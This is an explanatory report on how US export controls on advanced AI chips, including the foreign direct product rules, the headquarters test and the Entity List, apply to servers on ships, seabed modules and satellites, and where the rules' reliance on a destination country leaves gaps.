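# How US export controls on AI chips apply to hardware at sea and in orbit

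## What the chip controls cover, and which chips are going to sea and into orbit

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civil and dual-use goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR.

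These rules were written with goods shipped from one country to another in mind. A few companies have since put servers on barges or on the seabed, a handful of satellites carry AI processors, and in November 2026 SpaceX got permission for up to one million orbital data centres. Satellites in orbit and ships on the high seas are not in any country, so how the controls apply to chips on board depends heavily on the wording of a few short definitions.

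### Why the United States restricts the chips

BIS wrote in its October 2022 rule that the Chinese government had "mobilized vast resources to support its defense modernization", partly through military-civil fusion, a strategy of using civilian industry and research for military purposes. Advanced chips improve data processing and analysis, including through AI, so BIS controlled the chips and the computers that contain them. It also separately controlled certain items intended for a supercomputer in China.

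The first version of the chip control depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. BIS ended this workaround a year later, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original four-part test with two simpler paragraphs. The same rule added entries to nine other product categories, so that an equally powerful chip would not escape the control because it was inside another product, such as encryption equipment.

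In January 2025 BIS went much further with a framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, meant to regulate the spread of advanced AI models and large chip clusters worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, but parts of the text, including a provision on the trained weights of AI models, were still in the code in April 2026.

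The US then loosened its policy towards China for one tier of chips. Under a rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and a US laboratory must test a sample before the chips leave. The most recent change, an interim final rule of November 2026, concerns remote access, the use of a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip.

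### Four questions for every transaction

A company first has to know whether its item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the regulations apply to it. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, covers everything inside the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items, including those caught by the foreign direct product rule because they were made with US technology, software or equipment. It leaves out items that another agency controls exclusively. The main such controls here are the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military goods and services and some spacecraft. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

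Every item on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that determines which controls apply. The two that matter most for AI are 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090, which covers the computers, circuit boards and components that contain them. From here on, "covered chip" means a chip or server under either code or under one of the related entries from 2023.

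The EAR sort destinations into country groups. Country Group D contains countries that worry the US government on security or proliferation grounds, and its subgroup D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Macau is not in D:5, so BIS often writes "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5" to mean roughly China and the other embargoed countries. The groups list only countries, so they don't include the high seas or low Earth orbit.

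The recipient matters because BIS keeps lists of companies and institutions that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. For covered chips, the location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters also matters, so a Chinese group's data centre in Malaysia does not count as an ordinary Malaysian customer.

Use is the last of the four. An end-use control requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item, whatever the destination, and it usually applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness that a fact is highly probable, as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness if the person disregarded warning signs or deliberately avoided seeing them, for example by asking no questions about a strange order.

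Even when these facts mean that a licence is required, a company can sometimes rely on a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without an individual licence if stated conditions are met.

### Export, reexport and transfer

All of this applies to particular kinds of event, and the EAR define three.

An **export** is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", including sending or taking an item out "in any manner". The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and certain changes in the registration, control or ownership of a spacecraft.

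A **reexport** occurs when someone sends an item subject to the regulations "from one foreign country to another foreign country". Matching provisions cover technology and spacecraft.

A **transfer (in-country)** is a change in the end use or end user of an item "within the same foreign country".

The first definition refers only to the place the item leaves. A server loaded onto a ship in Los Angeles has gone out of the United States once the ship sails beyond US waters, even if it never reaches another country. (The same reading would make every rocket launch an export, but a separate rule prevents that.) The other two definitions refer to foreign countries. BIS guidance explains that phrase as meaning a country other than the United States, and the high seas, though outside the United States, are not a country.

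Suppose a company lawfully exports a rack of covered chips to a floating data centre in the middle of the Pacific and later sells it to a new owner, who leaves it where it is. The end user has changed, but not within a foreign country, so on a literal reading there was no transfer (in-country). If the new owner instead moves the rack to another vessel nearby, it has not gone from one foreign country to another, so it is hard to call the move a reexport. The definition of reexport also includes taking an item "to or from such countries in any manner", and a government lawyer might rely on those words when one end of the voyage is in a port, but they offer less support when both ends are at sea.

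When an item passes through one or more countries on its way to a known destination, the EAR treat the shipment as an export or reexport to that destination. A chip on a ship bound for Shanghai is therefore on its way to China for the whole voyage. The hard cases are chips that stay on a ship or satellite.

Under the January 2026 rule, which of the three labels fits can change how officials review a licence application. An H200 going from the United States to a buyer in China gets case-by-case review. If the same chip goes to the same buyer from a warehouse in Singapore, that is a reexport, and officials presume denial. The consequences are larger if no label fits. The rule cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its legal basis, and describes the relevant section as authorising BIS to regulate "exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)" of items under US jurisdiction. BIS has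 other powers, notably over what US citizens and companies do to support certain foreign projects. But a licence requirement for a chip has to apply to a specific event, and the drafters may not have provided for a sale in mid-ocean.

### How strong a chip has to be

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines how many operations the chip performs each second with how long the numbers are. The formula is

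TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip operates on, such as 8 or 16 bits. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

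Take the H200. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes a shortcut, known as sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The regulations disregard the shortcut, which halves the rate to 1,979 trillion. That is already the industry's count, with the factor of 2 inside it, so the MacTOPS figure is 989.5:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

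At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, and the answer is the same.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under paragraph .a of 3A090, the stricter of the two main paragraphs. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also qualify if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon, is high enough. BIS considers density because otherwise a buyer could build a powerful machine from many small, efficient chips that each stayed under the main threshold.

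The January 2026 rule uses the same measure to define which chips China may be able to buy. Their TPP must be below 21,000, and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent under the limit, so it seems fair to guess that BIS chose the number with that chip in mind. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip has a TPP of about 140,000, based on the company's figure of 35,000 trillion operations per second for training with 4-bit numbers.

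Licence applicants have to state the aggregate TPP of a shipment, which the regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, define as the sum of the TPP of each chip. A standard rack of 72 Rubin chips has an aggregate TPP of roughly ten million.

### Chips in orbit

The largest project by far is Starmind, SpaceX's plan for a constellation of satellites that process data in space and send the results down. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio spectrum. The FCC's public notice (2026) describes a system of up to one million satellites and quotes SpaceX calling it a "first step" towards a civilisation that can harness the full power of the Sun. The commission approved the plan on 25 November 2026. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026),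 the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres.

The FCC granted only part of SpaceX's application, with conditions, and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the first satellite has to be up by 2033, and Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) adds that the licence requires all one million by 2040. If SpaceX waited until 2033 to start, it would have to launch about 140,000 satellites a year, or nearly 400 a day, to meet the 2040 deadline. Each year's total would be several times the number of satellites now working in orbit. The approval covers spectrum and the operation of the satellites, so export controls on the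 chips on board remain a matter for BIS and, in some cases, the State Department.

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a server system for orbit that it designed with SpaceX. It is a version of the company's Vera Rubin NVL72, the 72-chip rack mentioned above. *Nvidia launches major space computing plan as Huang testifies to Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that it is about a third of the size with the same computing density. It runs on solar power, has no internal cables and is built to withstand radiation. Cooling is difficult because a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so the system pumps liquid past the chips and out to fold-out radiators. *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space Than Sell Them to Gamers* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the system as the intended backbone of Starmind and doubts that it will work as promised or be profitable.

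For export controls, the choice of chip matters more than the engineering doubts. Earlier satellite computers mostly used processors that fall well below the thresholds in 3A090. Kyber Galaxy would put Nvidia's strongest chips in orbit, the same generation as those used on the ground, and it would be a standard product that other satellite companies can buy.

The hardware launched so far is tiny by comparison. In November 2025 Starcloud, a US start-up, launched a satellite of about 60 kilograms carrying a single Nvidia H100. The H100 has the same processing power as the H200, and therefore the same TPP of 15,832, so this is clearly a covered chip in orbit. According to Giella, the company has raised $250 million this year towards something much bigger. Axiom Space, which is building a commercial space station, sent a small Amazon computer to the International Space Station in 2022 and launched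 its first orbital data centre hardware earlier in 2026. Axiom speaks of growing "from kilowatts to megawatts", which suggests that it now operates at the kilowatt scale. Google is testing hardware for Project Suncatcher, its plan to fly its own AI chips.

China has launched more satellites for this purpose than anyone else, though not those with the most computing power per satellite. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government, launched the first twelve satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation. They plan about 2,800. Laser links connect the satellites, and the builders put the combined capacity of the first twelve at five quadrillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, as is usual for such figures, the twelve together match about two and a half H100s. Whether US law covers them depends on whose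 chips they carry. A Chinese chip made without US technology and launched on a Chinese rocket is outside the EAR, however powerful it is.

Starcloud's H100 and the dozen Chinese satellites have a combined TPP of around 55,000, less than half that of a single Rubin chip on the ground.

### Chips at sea

Putting servers in the sea is an older idea than putting them in orbit. Cooling is again the reason, but here the surrounding water helps. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands. It brought the container up two years later and found that fewer of the servers had failed than on land, but did not pursue the project. In 2021 Nautilus Data Technologies opened a data centre of about seven megawatts, cooled by river water, on a barge at Stockton, California.

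China has put undersea data centers into commercial use. The company Highlander has been lowering data modules to the seabed off Lingshui, in Hainan province, since the end of 2022. In February 2025 it added one with more than 400 servers for AI and other demanding work. A second site, off Shanghai's Lingang district, gets most of its power from offshore wind. Construction there finished in October 2025. The full plan is for 24 megawatts, but the first phase is only 2.3. An H200 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so the first phase could power fewer than 2,000 of them, even if it powered nothing else.

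Larger floating projects are mostly still plans. In July 2025, the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, an affiliate of the Turkish power-ship operator Karpowership, signed a memorandum of understanding to develop a data centre on a converted ship, with a capacity of 20 to 73 megawatts and a target date of 2027. The memorandum is a preliminary agreement, not a construction contract. Panthalassa, a company in Oregon, is developing wave-powered floating platforms that would run AI models in the open ocean and send the answers back by satellite.

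That last design is unusual. The barge at Stockton floats on a US river, the Orkney container lay in British waters, and the modules off Hainan and Shanghai lie close to the Chinese coast. It is clear which country each of these servers is in, and a covered chip on its way to Lingang is on its way to China. Most plans for converted ships also assume a berth in a port, where the ship can connect to power and fibre. A platform that drifts in international waters is not tied to a country in this way, which makes the phrase "foreign country" hard to apply.

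## Rules that follow the chip and its owner wherever the hardware is

Chips on a platform drifting in mid-ocean are almost always still subject to the EAR, even though the platform may not be in any country. That status depends mostly on where an item comes from and what technology went into it, and neither changes when a ship leaves port. Some licence requirements, however, depend on the country a chip is going to, which makes them hard to apply at sea or in orbit. Others depend on who the buyer is, and apply there much as they do on land.

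### What is subject to the EAR

Besides everything in the United States, even goods in transit between two foreign countries, and "all U.S. origin items wherever located", section 734.3 covers three kinds of foreign-made item. In the August 2026 text, which BIS publishes as *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they are:

- foreign-made items that contain more than a certain share of controlled US parts or software;
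- foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of certain technology or software;
- foreign-made items from a plant that is itself a direct product of this kind, or that depends on equipment that is.

The phrase "wherever located" has no exception for the sea or space. A chip made in Arizona stays subject to the EAR on a ship, on the seabed or in orbit, however often it changes hands.

A chip sold by an American company is not necessarily of American origin. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes most of them in Taiwan. A Taiwanese-made chip in a satellite factory in Texas is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. Once it leaves the country, its status depends on the categories for foreign-made items.

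### Foreign products with American parts

For a foreign-made product with American parts, the test is how much of its value comes from controlled US content, meaning parts and software that would need a licence to go where the product is going. If the share is 10 percent or less, the product can go to any country without being subject to the EAR on this ground. The limit is 25 percent for countries outside Group E, a short list of states under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. Lawyers call these limits the de minimis thresholds. The exporter calculates the share and must keep a record of the calculation.

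Suppose a Japanese company builds a server worth $350,000 around eight US-made AI chips, at $30,000 each, for a customer in Malaysia. The chips account for $240,000, or 69 percent, so the server is subject to the EAR. If the company instead puts one of the chips in a $20 million satellite, the share is 0.15 percent, and the chip does not bring the satellite under the regulations. (The company still had to obtain the chip lawfully.)

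The thresholds have exceptions. The more sensitive kinds of US-made spacecraft parts count in any quantity if the finished product is going to a country in Group D:5. Exporters also cannot rely on the thresholds when section 744.24, the new rule on data centres that sell remote access, applies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

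The thresholds are also hard to apply on the high seas because they cover reexports "made to" a country. The 10 percent limit covers reexports to any country, and the 25 percent limit covers those to any country outside Group E. On a strict reading, neither covers a delivery to a platform in mid-ocean, so even a trace of controlled US content might make the product subject to the EAR. BIS probably did not intend this, but a company that wanted to rely on the more generous reading would be wise to ask BIS first.

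### The advanced computing rule

US export controls apply to chips made in Taiwan mainly through the foreign direct product rules. A direct product is the immediate result of using a particular technology or piece of software, such as a chip made from design data. BIS has written several of these rules for different goods and buyers. The one for AI chips is section 734.9(h), usually called the advanced computing rule, and it covers items that meet both a product test and a destination test.

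The product test begins with the kind of item. It must be a chip under 3A090, a computer under 4A090, a product under one of the related entries, or the technology behind the chips and computers. The item also needs one of two links to US technology:

- **Technology:** somebody made the item directly with technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of 27 listed codes, which cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and encryption.
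- **Plant:** the item comes from a plant outside the United States that is a direct product of US-origin technology or software under those codes, or that has a "major component" which is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one machine can be enough.

The destination test is much easier to meet, because anyone who ships a chip knows that it has a destination. The exporter must have knowledge that the item is "destined to any location worldwide", or that it will go into a computer or other equipment destined to any such location. The equipment must have its own ECCN, which excludes ordinary goods that are not on the control list.

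Until January 2025, the destination test depended on country groups and the recipient's headquarters. The AI Diffusion Rule made the test worldwide, to match a worldwide licence requirement that BIS never enforced. The November 2026 rule rescinded that requirement but, as Morrison Foerster point out, kept the worldwide scope of the advanced computing rule. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over covered chips in far more places than it requires a licence for.

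The rule uses the word "location" rather than "country", so it plainly covers the high seas. Whether it covers orbit is less clear, because "worldwide" could mean only places on Earth. This uncertainty would rarely affect a new satellite, since its chips must first pass through a factory and a launch site on Earth, but it could affect a sale of the satellite after launch.

A separate part of the destination test covers technology that a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country has developed for producing a chip. If a designer in Shanghai sends its plans to a foundry in Taiwan, the plans themselves can be subject to the EAR.

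Chips made in China are also subject to the EAR if the foundry depends on machines that are the direct product of US technology and the chips are powerful enough to be covered chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, partly for this reason. Chips on Chinese satellites could also be subject to the EAR, if any are powerful enough.

### A chip from California, Taiwan and Korea

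Take a chip that engineers design in California and a foundry makes in Taiwan, and that a Korean company then builds into a server.

The chip has a TPP above 4,800, so it falls under 3A090. The foundry makes it directly from US design data, which are controlled technology, and this alone meets the product test. The chip would still meet the test if the design work moved to London, because advanced foundries depend on etching, deposition and inspection machines from US companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The foundry also knows that the chip is going to Korea, which meets the destination test because that test covers any location worldwide. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR before it leaves Taiwan.

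For certain advanced logic chips, foundries and packaging companies must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, rather than simply accept the designer's word that it is too weak to be covered. An April 2026 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve designers or packaging companies that BIS has approved, or designers that meet set criteria. The November rule narrowed these options for designers in certain countries.

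In Korea, the assembler must apply the product test again, this time to the server. A server built around the chip falls under 4A090. If the assembler follows a US company's server design, the server will normally be a direct product of controlled US technology. If the assembler uses its own design, the server is still subject to the EAR when essential equipment in the plant, including testing machines, is a product of listed US technology.

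In theory, a server could meet neither condition. The rules on chipmaking equipment cover a machine that *contains* a chip from a plant with US tools. The advanced computing rule has no such wording, so a covered chip would not automatically bring the whole server under the EAR. Building a competitive server this way would be difficult, and the foundry would still have to comply with the EAR when it shipped the chips. To reduce uncertainty in the supply chain, a supplier may sign a model certificate stating that an item would be subject to the EAR under one of these rules, but it doesn't have to.

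### Licence requirements that depend on the country

The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026 and set the current list of countries for which covered chips need a licence. The list begins with Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Morrison Foerster describe the change for these groups as restoring the earlier requirements. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, including several former Soviet republics. D:4 concerns missile technology and includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D:5 is the arms embargo group.

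BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert chips to someone else. The requirement for these five countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The Korean company could thus send its server to a Japanese customer in Osaka without a licence. It would need a licence to send the server to a local data centre operator in Singapore. If the server went to an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore instead, the Korean company would not need a licence but would have to report the shipment.

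Four of the five new countries lie around the Strait of Malacca, so a floating data centre in the region could easily move between places where the licence requirement applies and places where it may not. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. But the Secretary can only designate an "additional country", which probably rules out the high seas.

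If the Korean server is going to a platform in the middle of the Pacific, none of these requirements applies as written. Section 744.7, which covers exports to vessels, can assign the export a country in some cases. Where it doesn't, whether a licence is needed depends on the buyer and the use.

### The headquarters test

Covered chips need a licence when the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement applies even if the recipient is physically somewhere else, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

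BIS issued the guidance because companies were unsure whether the test still existed. The test dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it from section 744.23 to section 742.6, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule. Exporters asked whether the test had gone too, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. The test still applies, and it covers chips under paragraphs .a and .b of 3A090, computers under the same paragraphs of 4A090, and the related entries. The November rule restates the test as existing law, and BIS calls its new control on remote access "a logical extension".

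The test suits the shipping industry, where owners often register each vessel under a separate company in a country such as Liberia or the Marshall Islands. If the ultimate parent is in Shanghai, the test applies however many companies stand in between, even if the ship never enters a port. The difficulty for an exporter is identifying the parent.

The headquarters test has limits. A company that its Chinese founders have moved to Singapore, and that has no parent in China, is not headquartered in China. The test also applies only when there is an export, a reexport or a transfer (in-country). If a Norwegian company lawfully buys a floating data centre and a Chinese group later acquires that company, the chips have not moved and their immediate user is the same company. It would be hard to call the acquisition a transfer even if the data centre were moored in Oslo, and harder if it were in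 mid-ocean.

### H200s for China

A licence requirement blocks a sale only if officials refuse the licence. In December 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The January 2026 rule put this into effect through case-by-case review of licence applications.

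The rule in the Federal Register sets other conditions besides the cap on volume and the laboratory test. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from products for American customers. The recipient must have security procedures and screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. The application must list any remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The testing laboratory must be American and financially independent of the parties, but it may test a sample rather than every chip. BIS expected the change to produce about 100 more licence applications a year.

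The easier policy does not extend to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. Officials still presume denial when a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau will use the chips outside those places. A data module on the seabed off Hainan is in China, so its operator can ask for case-by-case review of an order for H200s. If the operator wants the same chips for a platform in the middle of the Pacific, it probably faces a presumption of denial. The operator could argue that the policy is for "end-users located in" China, and that it is located in Hainan wherever its hardware is. But BIS also describes the policy as one for exports "destined to China or Macau", and chips sent to the platform would not be going to either.

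### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items need a licence, and for many this means everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary laptops. The requirement applies if the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary, the final recipient or the end user. It therefore applies to a listed satellite operator whatever orbit its satellite is in.

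Some Entity List entries carry a footnote that makes more foreign-made goods subject to the EAR. BIS first used this kind of footnote against Huawei. In 2022, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, it used one against Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. The October 2022 rule in the Federal Register applied footnote 4 to 28 of them.

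For these parties, the rule can cover a foreign-made item that is not a covered chip. It applies, regardless of destination, if the item was made with listed US technology or in a plant with such equipment, and the exporter knows that a footnote 4 party is involved in the transaction or will have the item built into equipment it has ordered. Much of the computing hardware now in orbit falls below the thresholds in 3A090, so the footnote could matter more than the chip rules for a listed satellite company.

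The affiliates rule, which BIS issued on 30 September 2025, would also extend these restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned by one or more parties on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that BIS modelled it on a rule the Treasury has long used for sanctions.

The 50 percent affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. After a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it for every country from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On that end date, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule is therefore not in effect in December 2026, although the published regulations still showed its wording in August.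 It will return in January unless BIS acts again.

The suspension matters less for covered chips, because the headquarters test already applies to most subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It matters more for weaker chips, for listed groups with headquarters outside the D:5 countries, and for joint ventures. For example, if three listed Chinese companies each own 20 percent of a shipowner in Singapore, the affiliates rule would add their shares together to get 60 percent. The headquarters test might not apply, because no single company is clearly the parent.

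### Supercomputers, military uses and US persons

Two older end-use controls are less useful away from land. The supercomputer control covers items for building, running or repairing a supercomputer, and its accompanying foreign direct product rule applies only if the machine is "located in or destined to the PRC or Macau". The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. An H200 reaches 67 trillion calculations a second at 64 bits, so about 1,500 of them would be enough, and a converted ship with 20 megawatts of power could easily run that many.

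A machine on such a ship in the Pacific is not located in China, even if its owner is Chinese. But if a Shanghai shipyard installs the servers, the machine is in China at that point, and the control applies to what goes into it.

The military end-use rule, section 744.21, is structured similarly for China, covering shipments to the country for a military use or user. For Russia and Belarus, BIS has gone further with a separate foreign direct product rule that has no geographical test. It applies when the exporter knows that certain listed military or procurement bodies are involved.

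Section 744.6 is different because it restricts what people do, not only where goods go. "U.S. persons", including citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law, need a licence to support certain activities connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or military intelligence. This applies wherever they are, even if the equipment is not subject to the EAR. An American engineer in Dubai who helped Chinese military intelligence operate a satellite with purely Chinese chips could break this rule. But the list of activities is narrow and does not include ordinary commercial AI services.

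### Which rules need a destination country

| Rule | What it depends on | Does it work without a destination country? |
|---|---|---|
| US origin | Where the item comes from | Yes |
| De minimis thresholds | Share of controlled US content, and the country of destination | Unclear |
| Advanced computing rule | US technology or equipment, and "any location worldwide" | Yes at sea, probably in orbit |
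| Country licence requirements | Country of destination | No |
| Headquarters test | Headquarters of the recipient or its ultimate parent | Yes |
| Entity List | Identity of the parties | Yes |
| Affiliates rule (suspended) | Ownership by listed parties | Yes, if it returns |
| Supercomputer control | A machine in or destined to China or Macau | No |
| Military end use, for China | Shipment to China, and the use or user | No |
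| Support by US persons | What a US person does | Yes |

The new control on remote access, section 744.24, also does not depend on a country, since it covers data centres "wherever located". But apart from the limits on US persons, every licence requirement in the table still applies only to an export, a reexport or a transfer (in-country).

BIS can deal with some doubtful cases by notifying a company, under section 734.9, that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR and needs a licence. Only two senior officials can give or direct such a notice, and they must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. The notice must be based on an existing foreign direct product rule, so it cannot extend control to items outside those rules. BIS could, for example, notify a satellite operator that it reads "worldwide" as including orbit.

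### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

Many of these rules bind foreign companies that handle foreign-made goods outside the United States, and other governments have long objected to this. The classic dispute was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, the Reagan administration restricted US exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign companies that made equipment with US technology under licence. The licensees included John Brown in Britain and AEG-Kanis in West Germany, which had contracts for turbines based on General Electric's designs.

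The European Community protested that the ban violated international law. States generally have the right to regulate what happens on their territory and what their nationals do abroad. The Community argued that neither right covered a European company working in Europe. It added that goods and technology have no nationality, so a turbine's American design could not give the United States power over the company that built it.

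France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain directed companies not to comply with the ban. A Dutch court ordered Sensor, an American-owned firm, to carry out its contract. President Reagan lifted the measures in November 1982, less than five months after extending them.

The United States replied that many of the companies had promised in their licence agreements to follow US export rules in return for the technology, and that American parents controlled the subsidiaries. It could also appeal to a principle that lets a state act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. The Community answered that a private contract cannot give a government powers over foreign companies that international law denies it.

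The argument from consent seems the strongest of these, at least where a company did sign such terms. It weakens as the chain grows longer. Under today's advanced computing rule, a Korean server maker can come within US jurisdiction because of a testing machine in its own plant, even if it has no contract with the chip's designer. The security argument is plausible for chips that help a rival's military, but if it justified any rule that a government tied to its security, it would leave few limits on what states could regulate abroad.

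Under section 734.1, Part 734 describes only how far BIS has used its legal authority, and statutes determine how far that authority extends. An American court would look mainly at what Congress had authorised, so the objection from international law is more useful to a foreign government than to a company on trial in the United States.

The objection that the United States is regulating conduct on another country's territory is somewhat weaker at sea and in orbit. In 1982 Washington was telling companies on French and British soil what to do. No government has territorial authority over the high seas, although the country whose flag a ship flies has its own claim to jurisdiction over it. The objection that American origin gives the United States no power over a foreigner's property is as strong in mid-ocean as it was in Europe.

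China also objects to this kind of reach. On 17 November 2026 its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Since 2021 the ministry has also been able to forbid Chinese companies from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustifiably extraterritorial, much as Britain did in 1982.

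Foreign chipmakers have mostly complied with the American rules. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chip orders in 2020, TSMC stopped taking new ones. TSMC depends on American machines, software and spare parts, and BIS can restrict the supply of all three.

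## How a ship or offshore platform is given a destination country

An exporter sending covered chips to a data centre on a barge may not know which country counts as the destination, because the barge may fly one country's flag, belong to a company in another and lie off the coast of a third. The EAR have no general rule for choosing among them. They do define how far the United States extends offshore, and they include a section on foreign vessels in port and, since October 2024, a one-sentence note on platforms in international waters. The Census Bureau, which collects export declarations, has its own rule for the high seas, which differs slightly from the note.

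### Where the United States ends

An export begins when an item leaves the United States, which BIS defines as the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and all other US territories and possessions. The definition also includes the offshore areas that the Submerged Lands Act assigns to the states, usually a belt three nautical miles wide, and the outer continental shelf beyond them. The shelf is the seabed and subsoil under US jurisdiction, which normally reaches at least 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from the coast. Congress had already counted the shelf as part of the country in the Export Administration Act of 1979 (U.S. Code, 2014). Oil companies probably benefited most, since many spare parts sent to rigs in the Gulf of Mexico would otherwise have been exports.

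The definition includes the shelf, which is land under water, but does not mention the water above it. A data centre moored to the seabed 50 nautical miles off Oregon is attached to the US shelf, so a company can deliver chips to it without exporting them. If the same platform drifts over that spot unmoored, the definition does not clearly cover it. In the letter *Exports to International Waters*, Bostic (2009), then head of the Census Bureau's foreign trade division, similarly wrote that shipments to vessels, platforms or buoys attached "permanently or temporarily" to the US shelf are generally not exports.

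The letter also counts the whole US territorial sea, which is 12 nautical miles wide, as US territory. The EAR definition doesn't do this explicitly. A platform drifting eight miles off Oregon is outside state waters and doesn't touch the seabed, so a very literal reader could call a delivery to it an export. BIS seems very unlikely to insist on this reading, because the United States claims full sovereignty over those waters.

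The owner's nationality does not affect whether a platform counts as being in the United States. If a foreign company moored a data centre to the US continental shelf, delivering chips to it would be a domestic shipment, just as it would be for a foreign-owned data centre in Texas. Towing the platform off the shelf and out to sea would be an export.

### Foreign coasts and the high seas

Exporters have to rely on the law of the sea to determine a foreign country's borders, because the EAR do not define them. A country's territory includes its ports and its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles out, so the destination of chips for a barge in the harbour at Johor is Malaysia.

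From 12 to 200 nautical miles offshore, the coastal country has rights over resources and certain installations but not full sovereignty. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2026) define international waters as those outside any country's territory and territorial sea, with an exception for vessels, platforms, buoys and undersea systems attached, even temporarily, to a country's continental shelf. For an export declaration, these count as being inside that country.

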